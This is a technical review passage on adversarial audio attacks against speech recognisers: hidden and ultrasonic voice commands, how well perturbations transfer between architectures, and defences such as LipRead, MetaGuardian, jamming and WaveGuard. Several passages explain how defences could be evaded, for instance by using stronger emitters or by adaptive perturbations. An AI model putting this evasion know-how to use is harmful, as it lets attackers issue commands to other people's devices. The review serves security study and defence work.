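*Practical Hidden Voice Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that garbles a spoken command until people hear only noise. A 2020 survey by Abdullah and colleagues, some of whom had developed the attack, lists it as having worked against 12 speech and speaker recognition systems. These included recurrent neural networks, which process sound step by step, and systems with hidden Markov models. Each garbled command took seconds and about ten queries to produce, and the attack worked over the air from about 30 cm.

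The attack works across architectures because it exploits information that most recognisers discard during feature extraction. For example, reversing a short stretch of speech changes the phase of each frequency but not its strength, so the features stay nearly the same whichever model receives them. Networks that learn their features from raw samples may be less vulnerable.

A method that works on many recognisers doesn't necessarily produce a single sound that works on all of them, because the attacker can use the ten or so queries to adjust each sound to its target. Abdullah and colleagues also asked the teams behind earlier attacks whether their sounds would work on other systems. The teams behind *Cocaine Noodles* and the black-box version of *Hidden Voice Commands* had not tested this but expected them not to, although both attacks rebuild commands from features. They had chosen sounds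 that one recogniser could only just transcribe, and another recogniser may have a slightly different limit.

The Kenansville attack, also from 2019, only causes errors. It removes the faintest frequency components of a recording, which recognisers evidently use but people hardly notice are gone. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, and the survey lists six systems on which the attack worked, including over telephone lines. The weakness these recognisers share is their reliance on faint detail, rather than a failure to preserve part of the sound.

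Olivier and Raj (2022) found the effect much weaker in an independent test, reported in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*. They ran this and other attacks on seven recognisers trained on audiobooks. Two were encoder-decoders, one with a recurrent network and one with a transformer, a network based on attention. Two more were CTC recognisers that used the encoders of those models. The other three were versions of wav2vec 2.0, which, like HuBERT, first learns from speech without transcripts.

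The Kenansville attack hardly raised the word error rate of any of the seven recognisers at signal-to-noise ratios above 20 dB. Below that, people could easily hear the distortion. Olivier and Raj noticed that the attack's published examples started from poorer recordings than their own, so the attack may work best on speech that is already difficult to recognise. If so, recording quality could matter as much as the recogniser's architecture.

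### Why targeted perturbations rarely transfer

An attacker who wants a second recogniser to output a particular sentence needs it to make the same series of mistakes as the first. Suppose the sentence has 20 letters and the perturbation has an independent 90% chance of producing each one on the second recogniser. The whole sentence then comes out right only about 12% of the time. Causing any error at all is much easier, because the second recogniser can make different mistakes from the first.

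Abdullah and colleagues tested targeted transfer under conditions that should have favoured it, using copies of DeepSpeech trained separately with the same architecture, data, settings and random seed. The copies still differed slightly because graphics processors do not perform every calculation identically each time. Perturbations computed for one copy almost never worked on another. According to Chen and colleagues, the test involved more than 17,000 perturbations and nine other copies.

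This result is strong evidence that architecture alone does not determine which perturbations work. If a perturbation fails on a nearly identical recogniser, its failure on a different architecture cannot be attributed to the architecture. However, the experiment used perturbations fitted closely to one model, and these may be unusually fragile.

Chen and colleagues tested that possibility in 2021. They used the same basic gradient method on version 0.1.0 of DeepSpeech, but computed perturbations that could also withstand the changes a sound undergoes when played in a room. They then gave the sounds that worked on this version to two later versions and two Microsoft services. The results for five phrases varied widely:

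| Target phrase | Sounds that worked on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 | Also worked on DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Also worked on Microsoft's programming interface | Also worked on Microsoft's website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "where is my car" | 141 | 99% | 85% | 64% |
| "how is the weather" | 78 | 17% | 96% | 91% |
| "open the front door" | 59 | 17% | 22% | 19% |
| "open the website" | 69 | 0% | 43% | 4% |
| "turn off the light" | 92 | 0% | 95% | 75% |

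Version 0.3.0 of DeepSpeech gave almost the same results as 0.2.0. The audio for "turn off the light" was computed for one version of the recogniser and failed every time on the next, but it worked 87 times out of 92 on Microsoft's interface. The sound probably contained enough of the spoken phrase for Microsoft's recogniser to pick it out, since similarity between models cannot explain this result.

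The strength of the perturbations supports this explanation. Signal-to-noise ratios were mostly between 4 and 12 dB, so the perturbations had roughly 6% to 40% of the original sound's energy. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute failed transfer to weak features of the target phrase.

The two surveys therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Perturbations that exploit the details of one set of parameters rarely transfer, as Abdullah and colleagues found. Stronger ones that resemble the command can transfer, even to a recogniser of unknown design, but people are more likely to notice them. A fairer comparison would test both kinds of perturbation on the same recognisers and have people listen to them.

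The altered songs in *CommanderSong*, computed for a Kaldi recogniser, transferred to a service from the Chinese company iFlytek but not to DeepSpeech. Abdullah and colleagues suspect that iFlytek used a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model. Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to the random noise that *CommanderSong* added during the search. Both explanations are plausible, and deciding between them would require knowing which recogniser iFlytek used.

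### Devil's Whisper and the use of a substitute model

In *Devil's Whisper* (2020), Chen and colleagues attacked commercial recognisers whose parameters were secret. They trained a substitute model on a target's responses so that they could calculate gradients. They explain that perturbations computed on the substitute alone transferred poorly. Combining the substitute with a large open-source recogniser largely solved the problem.

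The substitute probably helped by imitating the target's particular behaviour on the chosen commands, while the open recogniser, trained on far more speech, probably steered the attack towards sounds that other recognisers would also transcribe as those commands.

According to Abdullah and colleagues, each attack sound takes about 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. The query count is far higher than the ten for a garbled command, but far lower than the hundreds of thousands they give for attacks that estimate gradients only by querying the target. They list three target systems and distances from 5 cm to 2 metres.

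*Devil's Whisper* shows that an attack can succeed without knowledge of the recogniser's architecture, but it gives little evidence about which architectures are most vulnerable. The recognisers' makers did not disclose their designs, and the attacker fitted the substitute model to each target. The attack therefore falls between a transfer attack and a direct one.

### Recognisers that share an encoder

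Olivier and Raj's tests of seven recognisers show more clearly what two models need to have in common for an attack to transfer between them. The third column gives the error rate when the perturbation only had to cause errors, at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB, so higher numbers mean better transfer. In the fourth column, the perturbation had to produce a chosen sentence, and the error rate measures how far the transcript was from that sentence, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

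| Perturbation computed on | Tested on | WER against the spoken words | WER against the attacker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent CTC | Encoder-decoder with the same encoder | 121% | 86% |
| Transformer CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent CTC | Transformer encoder-decoder | 34% | 108% |
| wav2vec base, tuned on 960 hours | wav2vec base, tuned on 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
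| wav2vec base, tuned on 100 hours | wav2vec base, tuned on 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| wav2vec base, tuned on 960 hours | wav2vec large | 46% | 91% |
| wav2vec large | wav2vec base, tuned on 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

Without an attack, all of these recognisers had error rates between about 3% and 6%. Errors transferred very well from the recurrent CTC recogniser to the encoder-decoder with the same encoder, but the attacker's chosen sentence did not transfer, so the decoder mattered a great deal for a targeted attack.

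The two smaller wav2vec recognisers shared pretrained parameters but had learned to transcribe from different amounts of speech. About half of the attacker's words transferred in one direction (a word error rate of 48%) and fewer in the other (61%). Olivier and Raj call this partial targeted transfer. A command could easily fail at these error rates, and the results do not show how often the complete sentence transferred.

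In a further attack, Olivier and Raj used only the pretrained wav2vec encoder, before it was trained to transcribe, and computed perturbations that changed its internal vectors. At 30 dB, these raised the word error rates of the two recognisers built on that encoder to 49% and 29%. The other five recognisers had error rates of at most 8%.

Those five included two CTC recognisers with other encoders and the large wav2vec model, so using CTC did not by itself make a recogniser vulnerable. The perturbations worked on recognisers that started from the attacked encoder's parameters. If a company fine-tunes a public encoder on private recordings, its recogniser may therefore be vulnerable even if the final parameters are secret, at least to attacks that cause errors. AudioHijack's success on commercial services closely related to open models fits this pattern.

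These results also qualify the earlier experiment with near-identical DeepSpeech copies. Those copies had the same design, but each learned its parameters from scratch, whereas fine-tuned recognisers start with parameters that another model has already learned. A shared architecture therefore does not guarantee shared weaknesses, but products from two companies can have them if both were fine-tuned from the same downloaded model.

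### From CTC recognisers to Whisper

The 2026 study *Hearing the Unspoken* tested whether noise designed to disrupt live speech recognition transfers to other recognisers. A small network, the generator, takes the start of a sentence as input and produces noise for three seconds of the speech that follows. The researchers trained one generator against wav2vec and another against HuBERT, then changed only the recogniser that transcribed the resulting audio.

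The perturbations had a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB. The researchers varied how much speech the attacker heard first and how long she then had to wait, in 12 combinations. The averages over these combinations were:

| Perturbation | WER of wav2vec | WER of HuBERT | WER of Whisper small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Generator trained against wav2vec | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| Generator trained against HuBERT | 8.4% | 19.2% | 4.4% |
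| One universal sound, computed for wav2vec | 13.3% | 8.5% | 4.6% |

The study's headline error rate of 35.6% comes from the most successful combination of settings in a direct attack on the wav2vec model that the generator had been trained against. With the same settings, the error rate was 19% on HuBERT and 4.9% on Whisper, which is within about one percentage point of Whisper's rate for clean speech.

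Whisper evidently resisted these perturbations, but the comparison does not show which part of its design was responsible. The researchers suggest that its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged stretch. Whisper also differs from wav2vec and HuBERT in other ways. It takes a spectrogram instead of raw samples, outputs word pieces instead of letters, processes clean speech on both sides of the three-second attack, and was trained on much more transcribed speech. Wav2vec and HuBERT are much more alike, and both were trained to transcribe on the same audiobook collection.

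*Hearing the Unspoken* describes the difference as a boundary between CTC and encoder-decoder recognisers. Earlier results from Olivier and Raj suggest that this boundary is not general. Their perturbations for a recurrent CTC recogniser raised a transformer encoder-decoder's word error rate from 4% to 34%, although the two recognisers did not share an encoder and the perturbations were weaker, at 25 dB. However, they fitted the perturbations to complete recordings, which give an attacker more information than the start of a sentence does. An encoder-decoder can still be vulnerable to transfer from CTC, so one Whisper model's resistance does not show that the whole family is resistant.

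Transfer also varied between the two CTC recognisers. It was stronger from wav2vec to HuBERT (an average error rate of 11.3%) than from HuBERT to wav2vec (8.4%). The researchers suspect that the models' different pretraining tasks explain this but did not test the idea. Any defence that compares two recognisers should allow for such transfer, since models with different names may share weaknesses.

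### Direct attacks on each recogniser

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Speech Robust Bench*: CTC recognisers as a group were more robust to adversarial attacks than encoder-decoders. But they computed the perturbations separately for each recogniser, with full access to its parameters, so their test measured robustness to direct attacks rather than to attacks transferred from another recogniser.

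Their main attack added a different perturbation to each recording, and it only had to cause errors. Another attack used one universal sound meant to disrupt many recordings. The table gives the resulting increase in word error rate for English speech, averaged over signal-to-noise ratios from 10 to 40 dB.

| Recogniser | Family | WER, clean speech | Increase, perturbation fitted to each recording | Increase, universal sound |
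|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec large | CTC | 9.7% | 31.1 points | 16.6 points |
| HuBERT XL | CTC | 8.4% | 36.8 points | 13.9 points |
| wav2vec large, self-trained | CTC | 7.7% | 41.0 points | 7.0 points |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | CTC | 6.0% | 71.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Parakeet, 1.1 billion parameters | Transducer | 5.9% | 69.1 points | 10.9 points |
| Canary | Encoder-decoder | 6.0% | 61.7 points | 14.8 points |
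| Whisper large | Encoder-decoder | 8.0% | 53.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Whisper medium | Encoder-decoder | 7.9% | 56.6 points | 3.7 points |
| Whisper base | Encoder-decoder | 9.6% | 88.5 points | 2.7 points |

This is consistent with *Hearing the Unspoken*, because Whisper can resist noise computed for wav2vec and still fail badly when an attacker computes the noise for Whisper itself. The second attack requires knowing Whisper's parameters. These are public, so Whisper's poor result under direct attack is a realistic concern for a company that uses the model unchanged.

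The table also gives little reason to credit CTC for the lower error rates. Wav2vec and HuBERT had those rates, while the CTC version of Parakeet did worse than every Whisper model in the table except the smallest. Parakeet's CTC and transducer versions, which have the same number of parameters, differed by only two points. In the Spanish tests, a large wav2vec recogniser did slightly worse than Whisper large, with an increase of 71 points compared with Whisper's 65. Pretraining without transcripts may explain the English results better than CTC does, but the models differ in too many ways to be sure.

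Earlier, Olivier and Raj had found the opposite when they attacked each recogniser directly. Their encoder-decoders were harder to attack than CTC recognisers with the same encoders. They forced the recurrent encoder-decoder to output a chosen sentence in 66% of attempts, compared with 91% for its CTC counterpart. The attack always worked on both transformers, but the encoder-decoder needed a slightly stronger perturbation, at 37 dB instead of 40 dB.

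Raj worked on both studies, and Shah and colleagues used the attack software that Olivier and Raj had released, so a difference in software is unlikely to explain why the rankings disagree. The studies tested different models. The pairs of models that shared an encoder give better evidence on CTC itself.

Differences within even those pairs may reflect the attack more than the recognisers. Olivier and Raj caution that greater depth can make an encoder-decoder's gradients less useful to an attacker without removing the model's weaknesses. Their genetic attack, which does not use gradients, supports this. At about 20 dB, it raised the error rate to 25.5% for the recurrent encoder-decoder and 24.3% for its CTC counterpart. For the transformer versions, the rates were 21.6% and 20.6% respectively. The encoder-decoders did no better than the CTC models, although the test covered only 100 recordings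 and such small differences could be due to chance.

No architecture family was consistently the most robust. Whisper base was the least robust model in the table when the attacker fitted a perturbation to each recording, and the most robust when a single perturbation had to work on all of them. Any claim that one architecture is safer should therefore specify the attack and what the attacker knows.

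### The same ultrasonic recording on several recognisers

Abdullah and colleagues list *DolphinAttack* and *Light Commands* as attacks that transfer. *DolphinAttack* worked on nine systems and *Light Commands* on four. But each device made its own recording, so these results do not compare recognisers on the same demodulated speech.

None of the main trials of ultrasonic or laser commands tested the same recording on recognisers of several known architectures. These trials therefore provide no controlled evidence that, for example, a CTC network accepts inaudible commands more readily than an encoder-decoder.

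Tests with ordinary distortion give a reason to expect some difference between architectures under the same attack. Shah and colleagues distorted speech in several ways, including adding noise and echo and cutting high or low frequencies. They scored each model on its increase in errors, giving more weight to errors under mild distortion than under severe distortion, so a lower score is better. With white noise, wav2vec large scored 26.0, Whisper large 2.9 and the Parakeet transducer 1.6. With echo and room acoustics, they scored 37.3, 4.5 and 11.8 respectively.

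A demodulated command can also be noisy and lack some frequencies, so Whisper large and the Parakeet transducer would probably recognise a poor ultrasonic recording more often than wav2vec large. They were also more vulnerable than wav2vec to perturbations fitted to each recording, so wav2vec might resist both kinds of hidden command better. However, it would make more errors on its owner's commands in a noisy room.

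This prediction may not hold for every distortion. The tests did not include the component that squaring adds to speech, which rises and falls with the voice and may affect recognisers differently from steady noise. General tolerance is also hard to summarise in one score. Whisper base scored 9.6 with white noise but 88.8 when the researchers amplified, resampled or filtered the speech, which was far worse than wav2vec large's 39.5.

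A better recogniser would probably help an attacker mainly near the limit of the attack's range. With a strong signal, even Sphinx recognised ultrasonic commands about as accurately as normal speech, so there was little room for improvement. When the signal is weak, a decoder that fills in missing sounds from context might complete a command that another recogniser would reject. But on a sleeping device, this would help the attacker only if the separate wake-word detector had also accepted the signal.

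## Tests of defences at the microphone

A defence at the microphone blocks or checks a sound before the recogniser processes it, so a manufacturer can replace a CTC network with an audio-language model without redesigning the defence. Some defences check the recording for signs of ultrasound, while others block the ultrasound or disrupt the command it carries.

### Traces in the recording

Roy and colleagues tested their detector against their own strong attack, using the array of 61 small emitters. They sent 984 commands to an Amazon Echo and 200 to phones while loudspeakers around the room played background noise. On average, the wake word worked in half of the attempts from 24 feet (7.3 metres). The greatest distances were 27 feet with Siri and 30 feet with Samsung's assistant. Complete commands had a slightly shorter range because the device had to recognise every word correctly. The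 phones checked the speaker's voice, but the researchers assumed that the attacker had a synthetic copy of the owner saying the wake word.

The LipRead detector measures three signs of the distortion that squaring adds to speech: the energy below 50 Hz, how closely that energy follows the voice, and how lopsided the waveform is. It compares these measurements with a fixed boundary, which its designers chose to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

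The LipRead experiments used recordings of seven hours of ultrasonic commands and five hours of people speaking. The paper's figures vary slightly from place to place, with recall (the share of attacks detected) at 98% or 99% and precision (the share of alarms that were real attacks) between 97% and 99%. When household noise reached 80 dB, louder than the 65 dB voice, LipRead still detected nearly all attacks but raised more false alarms.

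Precision depends on how common attacks are, and attacks made up more than half of these recordings. If the test counted each hour of recording equally, the figures imply that LipRead rejected between 1% and 4% of genuine commands. An owner who gives ten commands a day would then have one to three rejected each week. Since few homes ever face an ultrasonic attack, nearly every command LipRead rejected would be genuine.

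Roy and colleagues also tried to get past their own detector. They altered the attack signal in 4,000 ways, 3,500 with random noise and 500 with more deliberate distortions, and checked that the device still obeyed the command. Some of these signals came close to genuine speech in their low-frequency energy and timing, so they added the third measurement, lopsidedness. In the final tests, four kinds of added noise made little difference, and overall accuracy stayed above 99%.

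LipRead's designers thought of these evasions themselves, and they acknowledge having no proof that others would fail. *EarArray* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2021) cites later work in which He, Bian and colleagues found a way to conceal all three traces. LipRead's results against altered signals therefore don't show whether it would stop a well-informed attacker.

NormDetect, a 2023 detector by Li, Ji and colleagues, checks for features of normal speech that an ultrasonic command lacks. According to *MetaGuardian*, NormDetect needs relatively little data and, like four other software defences, stops more than 90% of attacks. To fool such a detector, an attacker would have to cancel the added distortion and also restore whatever her emitter and the victim's microphone had removed from the speech.

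Another detector, Void, tries to distinguish live voices from loudspeakers by patterns in the spectrum. *GhostTalk* (Wang, Guo and Yan, 2022) quotes Void's published results, in which it let through none of the ultrasonic commands but 8.7% of ordinary recordings replayed through a loudspeaker.

### Differences between microphones

A 500 Hz sound has a wavelength of about 69 centimetres, so it bends easily around a smart speaker and reaches microphones on all sides at similar strength. At 25 kHz the wavelength is only 1.4 centimetres, and the device blocks much of the sound from reaching the microphones at the back. Each microphone turns the ultrasound it receives into speech, so the recorded speech also differs in strength between microphones.

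EarArray measures how much the strength of the speech varies between microphones and how similar the spectra of the two most different recordings are. From these measurements, a simple classifier detects whether the sound arrived as ultrasound.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues could not record all the microphones separately on any commercial device, so they built a cylinder with five microphones and a phone-sized block with three. They collected 500 spoken commands from 25 volunteers and played them both aloud and by ultrasound on a 40 kHz carrier. A separate test also used carriers of 25 and 32 kHz. The cylinder identified ultrasonic commands with 99% accuracy. Across five commands, it correctly classified between 98.4% and 100% of both the attacks and the genuine speech. The block's accuracy was at least 96.8%.

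The cylinder's microphone layout suited the method better than the layout of most smart speakers would. It had four microphones around its side and one on top, whereas the commercial speakers that the researchers list have all of theirs on top. The device's body would block sound more evenly across those microphones, so a maker might have to move some of them to match the 99% result.

Roy and colleagues had already considered comparing signal strength across microphones. They rejected the idea because, although it worked well against one source of ultrasound, two beams from opposite directions evened out the strengths until the attack looked like ordinary speech. Zhang, Ji and colleagues repeated this evasion with two emitters on opposite sides of their cylinder. When both were 60 cm away, detection fell to 85.7%. Five microphones evidently make the evasion harder, since two opposite beams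 still leave parts of the cylinder in shadow. An attacker could add a third or fourth emitter, which the researchers did not test, but would have to place them all around the victim's device.

EarArray's detection accuracy stayed above 97% even when the attacker hid the emitter behind an obstacle or used reflections from nearby walls. EarArray also identified roughly which side the attack came from, with at least 97.89% accuracy, which could help an owner look for the emitter.

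### Filters in front of the microphone

A manufacturer could add a second microphone that picks up ultrasound directly. Roy and colleagues expected this to be enough to detect attacks, but wanted a method that existing devices could use. A filter ahead of the part that distorts the signal would also help, but the obstacles that Ning, Wang and Tang describe in *MetaGuardian* are mainly cost and access. That part is inside a sealed microphone package, designs vary between manufacturers, and an external electronic filter would need its own sensor and power supply.

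MetaGuardian filters the sound before it reaches the microphone. It is a small piece of 3D-printed resin that covers the microphone's opening and has side channels for ordinary speech. Inside are three tiny cavities that resonate at ultrasonic frequencies and absorb sound there, much as blowing across a bottle excites one particular tone. The resonant frequency is approximately

f = v / (4(h + r)),

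where v is the speed of sound, h the depth of the cavity and r the radius of its neck. Without the correction for the neck, a cavity 4.8 mm deep resonates near 18 kHz and one 2 mm deep near 43 kHz.

One cavity blocks only a narrow band, so covering the range from 16 to 40 kHz would normally take about 13 cavities. When the cavities are 0.1 mm apart, they influence each other and absorb over wider bands, so three are enough. In simulations and measurements, less than 15% of the ultrasound got through. If that figure refers to amplitude, the copy of the command would shrink to about 2% of its former amplitude under the square law.

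The researchers fitted MetaGuardian to five phones and four smart speakers, including an iPhone 16 Pro, a Pixel 8 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot. They attacked each device with three kinds of ultrasonic or near-ultrasonic command, 30 times per test. Every attempt failed at the distances that earlier studies had reported for these attacks. Some would probably have failed anyway, because Roy and colleagues' attack succeeds only about half the time at 7.6 metres without a filter. In a harder test at half a metre, MetaGuardian blocked more than 93% of attacks. Blocking 28 of 30 attacks is compatible with a true rate between about 78% and 99%.

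A passive filter raises no false alarms, but it could make the owner's speech harder for the device to recognise. Ning, Wang and Tang tested this with three ordinary commands in synthetic voices and those of 20 volunteers, and the devices recognised all of them. The filter may also interfere with legitimate uses of ultrasound, such as gesture recognition. The researchers did not test attackers who change frequency during the attack or otherwise adapt to the filter. Such an attacker might look for a frequency that the cavities absorb less well, or use more power at close range.

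### Cancelling and jamming ultrasound

He, Bian and colleagues (2019) built a system that detects an ultrasonic attack signal and cancels it by emitting an inverted copy. MetaGuardian's comparison of defences lists the system's success rate as above 90%. Ning and colleagues, whose own attack is portable, consider cancellation more effective than detection but say it needs bulky equipment and has a limited range. Zhang, Ji and colleagues add that constant ultrasound may cause headaches or nausea and disturb dogs and cats.

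Liu, Zhu and colleagues jammed ultrasonic commands with the phone's own loudspeaker, without needing an emitter array or a copy of the attack. They tested this defence partly against an improved attack that sends commands through tabletops, and they use the name SUAD for both the defence and the attack.

The SUAD attack corrects for the dispersion that distorts commands as they travel through a table. Microphones attached to the table locate the phone from the sound it makes when its owner puts it down. Software then imitates the owner's voice from about five seconds of speech and distorts the command in advance, so that the table largely undoes the distortion. On six phones, the median activation rate was above 89.8%, compared with at most 74% for the earlier tabletop attack by Yan and colleagues. For complete commands, SUAD's median was above 82.8%.

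In a test of distance, both attacks worked every time up to 55 cm, so dispersion seems to matter mainly further away. On a wooden table, SUAD still worked half the time at 158 cm and the earlier attack at 110 cm. On steel, the corresponding distances were 121 and 49 cm. Yan and colleagues had reached 9.1 metres with the earlier attack along an aluminium sheet. The metals and equipment differed, but such a large gap suggests that the comparison may understate what the earlier attack can do.

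In this defence, the phone continuously plays a weak signal at around 18 kHz. When an ultrasonic command arrives, the squared term in the microphone's response multiplies the two signals and produces interference at speech frequencies. Without an attack, there is no strong ultrasound for the signal to combine with, so the owner's voice remains clear.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues tested the jamming on phones attacked from 50 cm with SUAD, DolphinAttack and the attack by Yan and colleagues. It blocked more than 98% of attempts with each attack. They also played 100 genuine wake commands during the attacks, and the assistants still responded despite the jamming. The tests only covered waking the phone, so they don't show how well the jamming protects an assistant that is already listening.

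The square law suggests two ways around this defence. If the attacker's ultrasound has amplitude A and the jamming signal has amplitude d, the copy of the command grows with A² and the interference with A · d. Doubling A makes the command four times as strong but the interference only twice as strong, so a powerful enough emitter should overcome the jamming. The attacker could also use a higher carrier frequency. The interference appears around the difference between the carrier and jamming frequencies, and with a 40 kHz carrier this is 22 kHz, which is too high to disturb speech.

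Liu, Zhu and colleagues did not test a stronger emitter or an attacker who knew about the jamming. They varied the carrier frequency and found that protection improved slightly at higher frequencies. This is hard to reconcile with the square law unless all the frequencies they tried were fairly close to 18 kHz.

SUAD also depends more on the recogniser than the other defences do. The researchers computed the jamming signal against a speech recogniser, as an attacker would compute a universal perturbation, until more than 70% of the characters were wrong. The signal then worked on phones from several makers, whose assistants presumably used other recognisers. Universal perturbations often transfer poorly between recognisers, so part of the effect may come from plain noise masking the command. A test with random ultrasonic noise of the same strength would show how much the computed pattern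 contributes and whether it needs updating when the recogniser changes.

### Dependence on the device

Defences at the microphone depend little on the recogniser but do depend on the device, most clearly in the case of LipRead. Ning, Wang and Tang recorded an ultrasonic command 30 times on five recent phones and calculated LipRead's three measurements. The low-frequency energy differed between phones by up to 17%, its match with the voice by 22% and the signal's lopsidedness by 81%. On three of the phones, an iPhone 14 Pro, a Xiaomi 14 and a Pixel 8 Pro, the combined score made the attack look like genuine speech.

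Zhang, Ji and colleagues had earlier found that lopsidedness revealed an attack on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4S or an iPhone SE. Roy and colleagues had developed LipRead partly on the closely related Galaxy S6, which may explain why the measurement worked for them.

Both groups were presenting rival defences. The failures also need not be permanent. A device maker knows which microphone each of its products uses and could set a separate boundary for each model. An app developer would find this much harder, because there are hundreds of phone models and many devices restrict access to the raw sound. Calibration also cannot recover evidence that never reaches the software, and a 2026 study of near-ultrasonic commands found that some devices filter out the evidence a correlation detector needs.

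EarArray does not rely on the microphone's distortion to recognise an attack, and its designers say that microphone hardware does not affect it. But one of the five microphones in their cylinder was less sensitive than the rest, which made genuine speech look uneven and slightly increased false alarms from some directions. A phone could have the same problem if its microphones age differently or collect dust.

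MetaGuardian must be shaped to fit the device and cover every microphone in use. SUAD needs a loudspeaker that can produce 18 kHz sound loud enough at the microphone. The maker of a smart speaker can design for either requirement, but a phone case or app meant for many models would have to be adapted and tested on each.

Another difficulty with detectors is deciding what to do after an alarm. Ning and colleagues object that detectors disable the assistant and so disrupt normal use. A device could instead reject only the suspicious command, but an attacker who sends ultrasound whenever the owner speaks might then block the owner's commands too. Filters avoid this problem because they never have to decide how to respond to an alarm.

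### Other routes into the microphone

Developers have tested most of these defences only against ultrasound in air. In the table, "plausible" and "unlikely" are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Ultrasound in air | Ultrasound through a table | Light | Electrical injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipRead | Tested | Plausible | Unlikely | Unclear |
| EarArray | Tested | Unclear | Plausible | Unclear |
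| Cancellation | Tested | Unclear | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| MetaGuardian | Tested | Unclear | Beam blocked, no command tested | Unlikely |
| SUAD | Tested | Tested | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A command sent through a table still relies on the microphone's squared response to sound, so it should leave the traces that LipRead measures. EarArray's classifier was trained on how ultrasound spreads through the air around a device, and vibration from the table may produce a different pattern. MetaGuardian covers the microphone's opening, but ultrasound could also enter through the phone's body.

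Commands sent by light should leave almost none of the traces that LipRead measures, and they contain no ultrasound for SUAD's jamming signal to combine with. Zhang, Ji and colleagues expect EarArray to detect a laser because only one microphone would receive a signal. They did not test this, and an attacker might light several microphones at once. They also mention that Sugawara and colleagues proposed comparing the signals from different microphones and placing a film in front of the diaphragm to block direct light.

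MetaGuardian's opaque resin cover blocks laser light from reaching the microphone. Ning, Wang and Tang shone a 60-milliwatt laser pointer at it from five angles, and a light sensor behind it detected nothing. They did not try sending a spoken command by laser to a working assistant, but such an attack works only if the light reaches the microphone, so the result is convincing as long as the cover leaves no gap.

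Electrical injection bypasses the opening. In *GhostTalk*, Wang, Guo and Yan injected speech into a smartphone through its power line. When they asked volunteers to pick out the injected recordings, only 15% of the answers were correct. An acoustic filter cannot stop a signal that never travels as sound, and Ning, Wang and Tang leave electromagnetic shielding to future work. LipRead might detect some electrical attacks if they pass through a nonlinear component, but a voltage that follows the speech directly would produce no distortion for it to detect.

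### Perturbations in the audible band

A song with a hidden command reaches the microphone as ordinary sound. It spreads around the device as speech does, passes through a filter that removes ultrasound and leaves no trace of demodulation. It contains no ultrasound for SUAD's jamming signal to mix with. These defences are designed not to disturb the owner's voice, so they also leave an audible perturbation intact.

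MetaGuardian includes a separate part for this case, a coiled channel that amplifies sound between 2 and 4 kHz. The phone version's simulated gain reached 78.8 times. Ning, Wang and Tang chose this band because it carries mainly consonants and, they argue, much of a typical perturbation. They tested five attacks, including CommanderSong and Devil's Whisper, each on the devices it suited. MetaGuardian stopped every attempt at the distances reported in earlier studies and more than 97% at 10 cm.

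The channel amplifies the music, speech and perturbation in that band alike, so it doesn't separate the attack from harmless sound. It probably works by changing the frequency balance that the attacker assumed when computing the perturbation. An attacker who owns the same cover could measure that change and include it in the calculation, as Li and colleagues did with the microphone in VRIFLE. Ning, Wang and Tang did not test such an attack, so their 97% applies only to perturbations computed without accounting for the cover.

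VRIFLE sends its perturbation by ultrasound, so an ultrasonic filter should weaken it before it reaches the recogniser. LipRead may be less effective, because Roy and colleagues designed it for spoken commands and say that it does not extend to other ultrasonic signals, such as jamming noise. A computed perturbation may lack the regular harmonics of a voice, and without them the low-frequency energy may not rise and fall in the pattern that LipRead detects.

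## Tests of defences in and after the recogniser

A command hidden in a song gets past defences that look for ultrasound, so the recogniser or its surrounding software has to deal with the command. Some defences look for signs of a perturbation and raise an alarm. Others change the recording or the recogniser so that the perturbation stops working. Most assume that a small change to the sound or the model will often destroy the forced transcript, while ordinary speech will still be transcribed correctly.

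An attacker who knows about a defence can account for it when computing the attack. These adaptive attacks are the more informative test, and some early defences failed it. One detector transcribed the first part of a recording separately and checked whether the result matched the start of the full transcript. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) report in *WaveGuard* that other researchers later fooled this detector every time with very little extra noise.

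### Distorting the recording and comparing transcripts

WaveGuard, the detector that Hussain and colleagues built, transcribes a recording x, distorts it with a function g and transcribes it again. It raises an alarm if

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t.

Here C is the recogniser and t is a threshold. The character error rate (CER) is the number of letters that differ between the two transcripts, divided by the length of the longer one.

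The researchers tried five distortions. Three are simple: lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it, rounding the samples to fewer values, and filtering out some frequencies. The other two rebuild the sound from a compact description of speech. Mel inversion keeps only the mel spectrogram and estimates a new waveform from it. Linear predictive coding (LPC) keeps a filter that imitates the vocal tract and feeds random noise through it.

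All five of WaveGuard's audio transformations worked well against attackers unaware of the defence. On DeepSpeech, a CTC network, and Lingvo, an encoder-decoder, WaveGuard classified at least 95% of recordings correctly when the attack made the recogniser output a chosen phrase. It also detected perturbations designed to withstand room echo. Accuracy was lower, at 83% to 92%, for a universal perturbation, which garbled DeepSpeech's transcripts without forcing a chosen phrase.

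The adaptive attack made both transcripts match the target text y by minimising

ℓ(x + δ, y) + ℓ(g(x + δ), y).

Hussain and colleagues tested this only on DeepSpeech. They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless recording. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

| Distortion | Peak of the perturbation relative to the speech | AUC |
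|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | −45.3 dB | – |
| Filtering | −44.1 dB | 0.45 |
| Rounding | −36.7 dB | 0.11 |
| Lower sampling rate | −32.7 dB | 0.31 |
| LPC | −29.4 dB | 0.94 |
| | −23.5 dB | 0.77 |
| | −16.7 dB | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | −29.4 dB | 0.97 |
| | −23.5 dB | 0.92 |
| | −15.1 dB | 0.48 |

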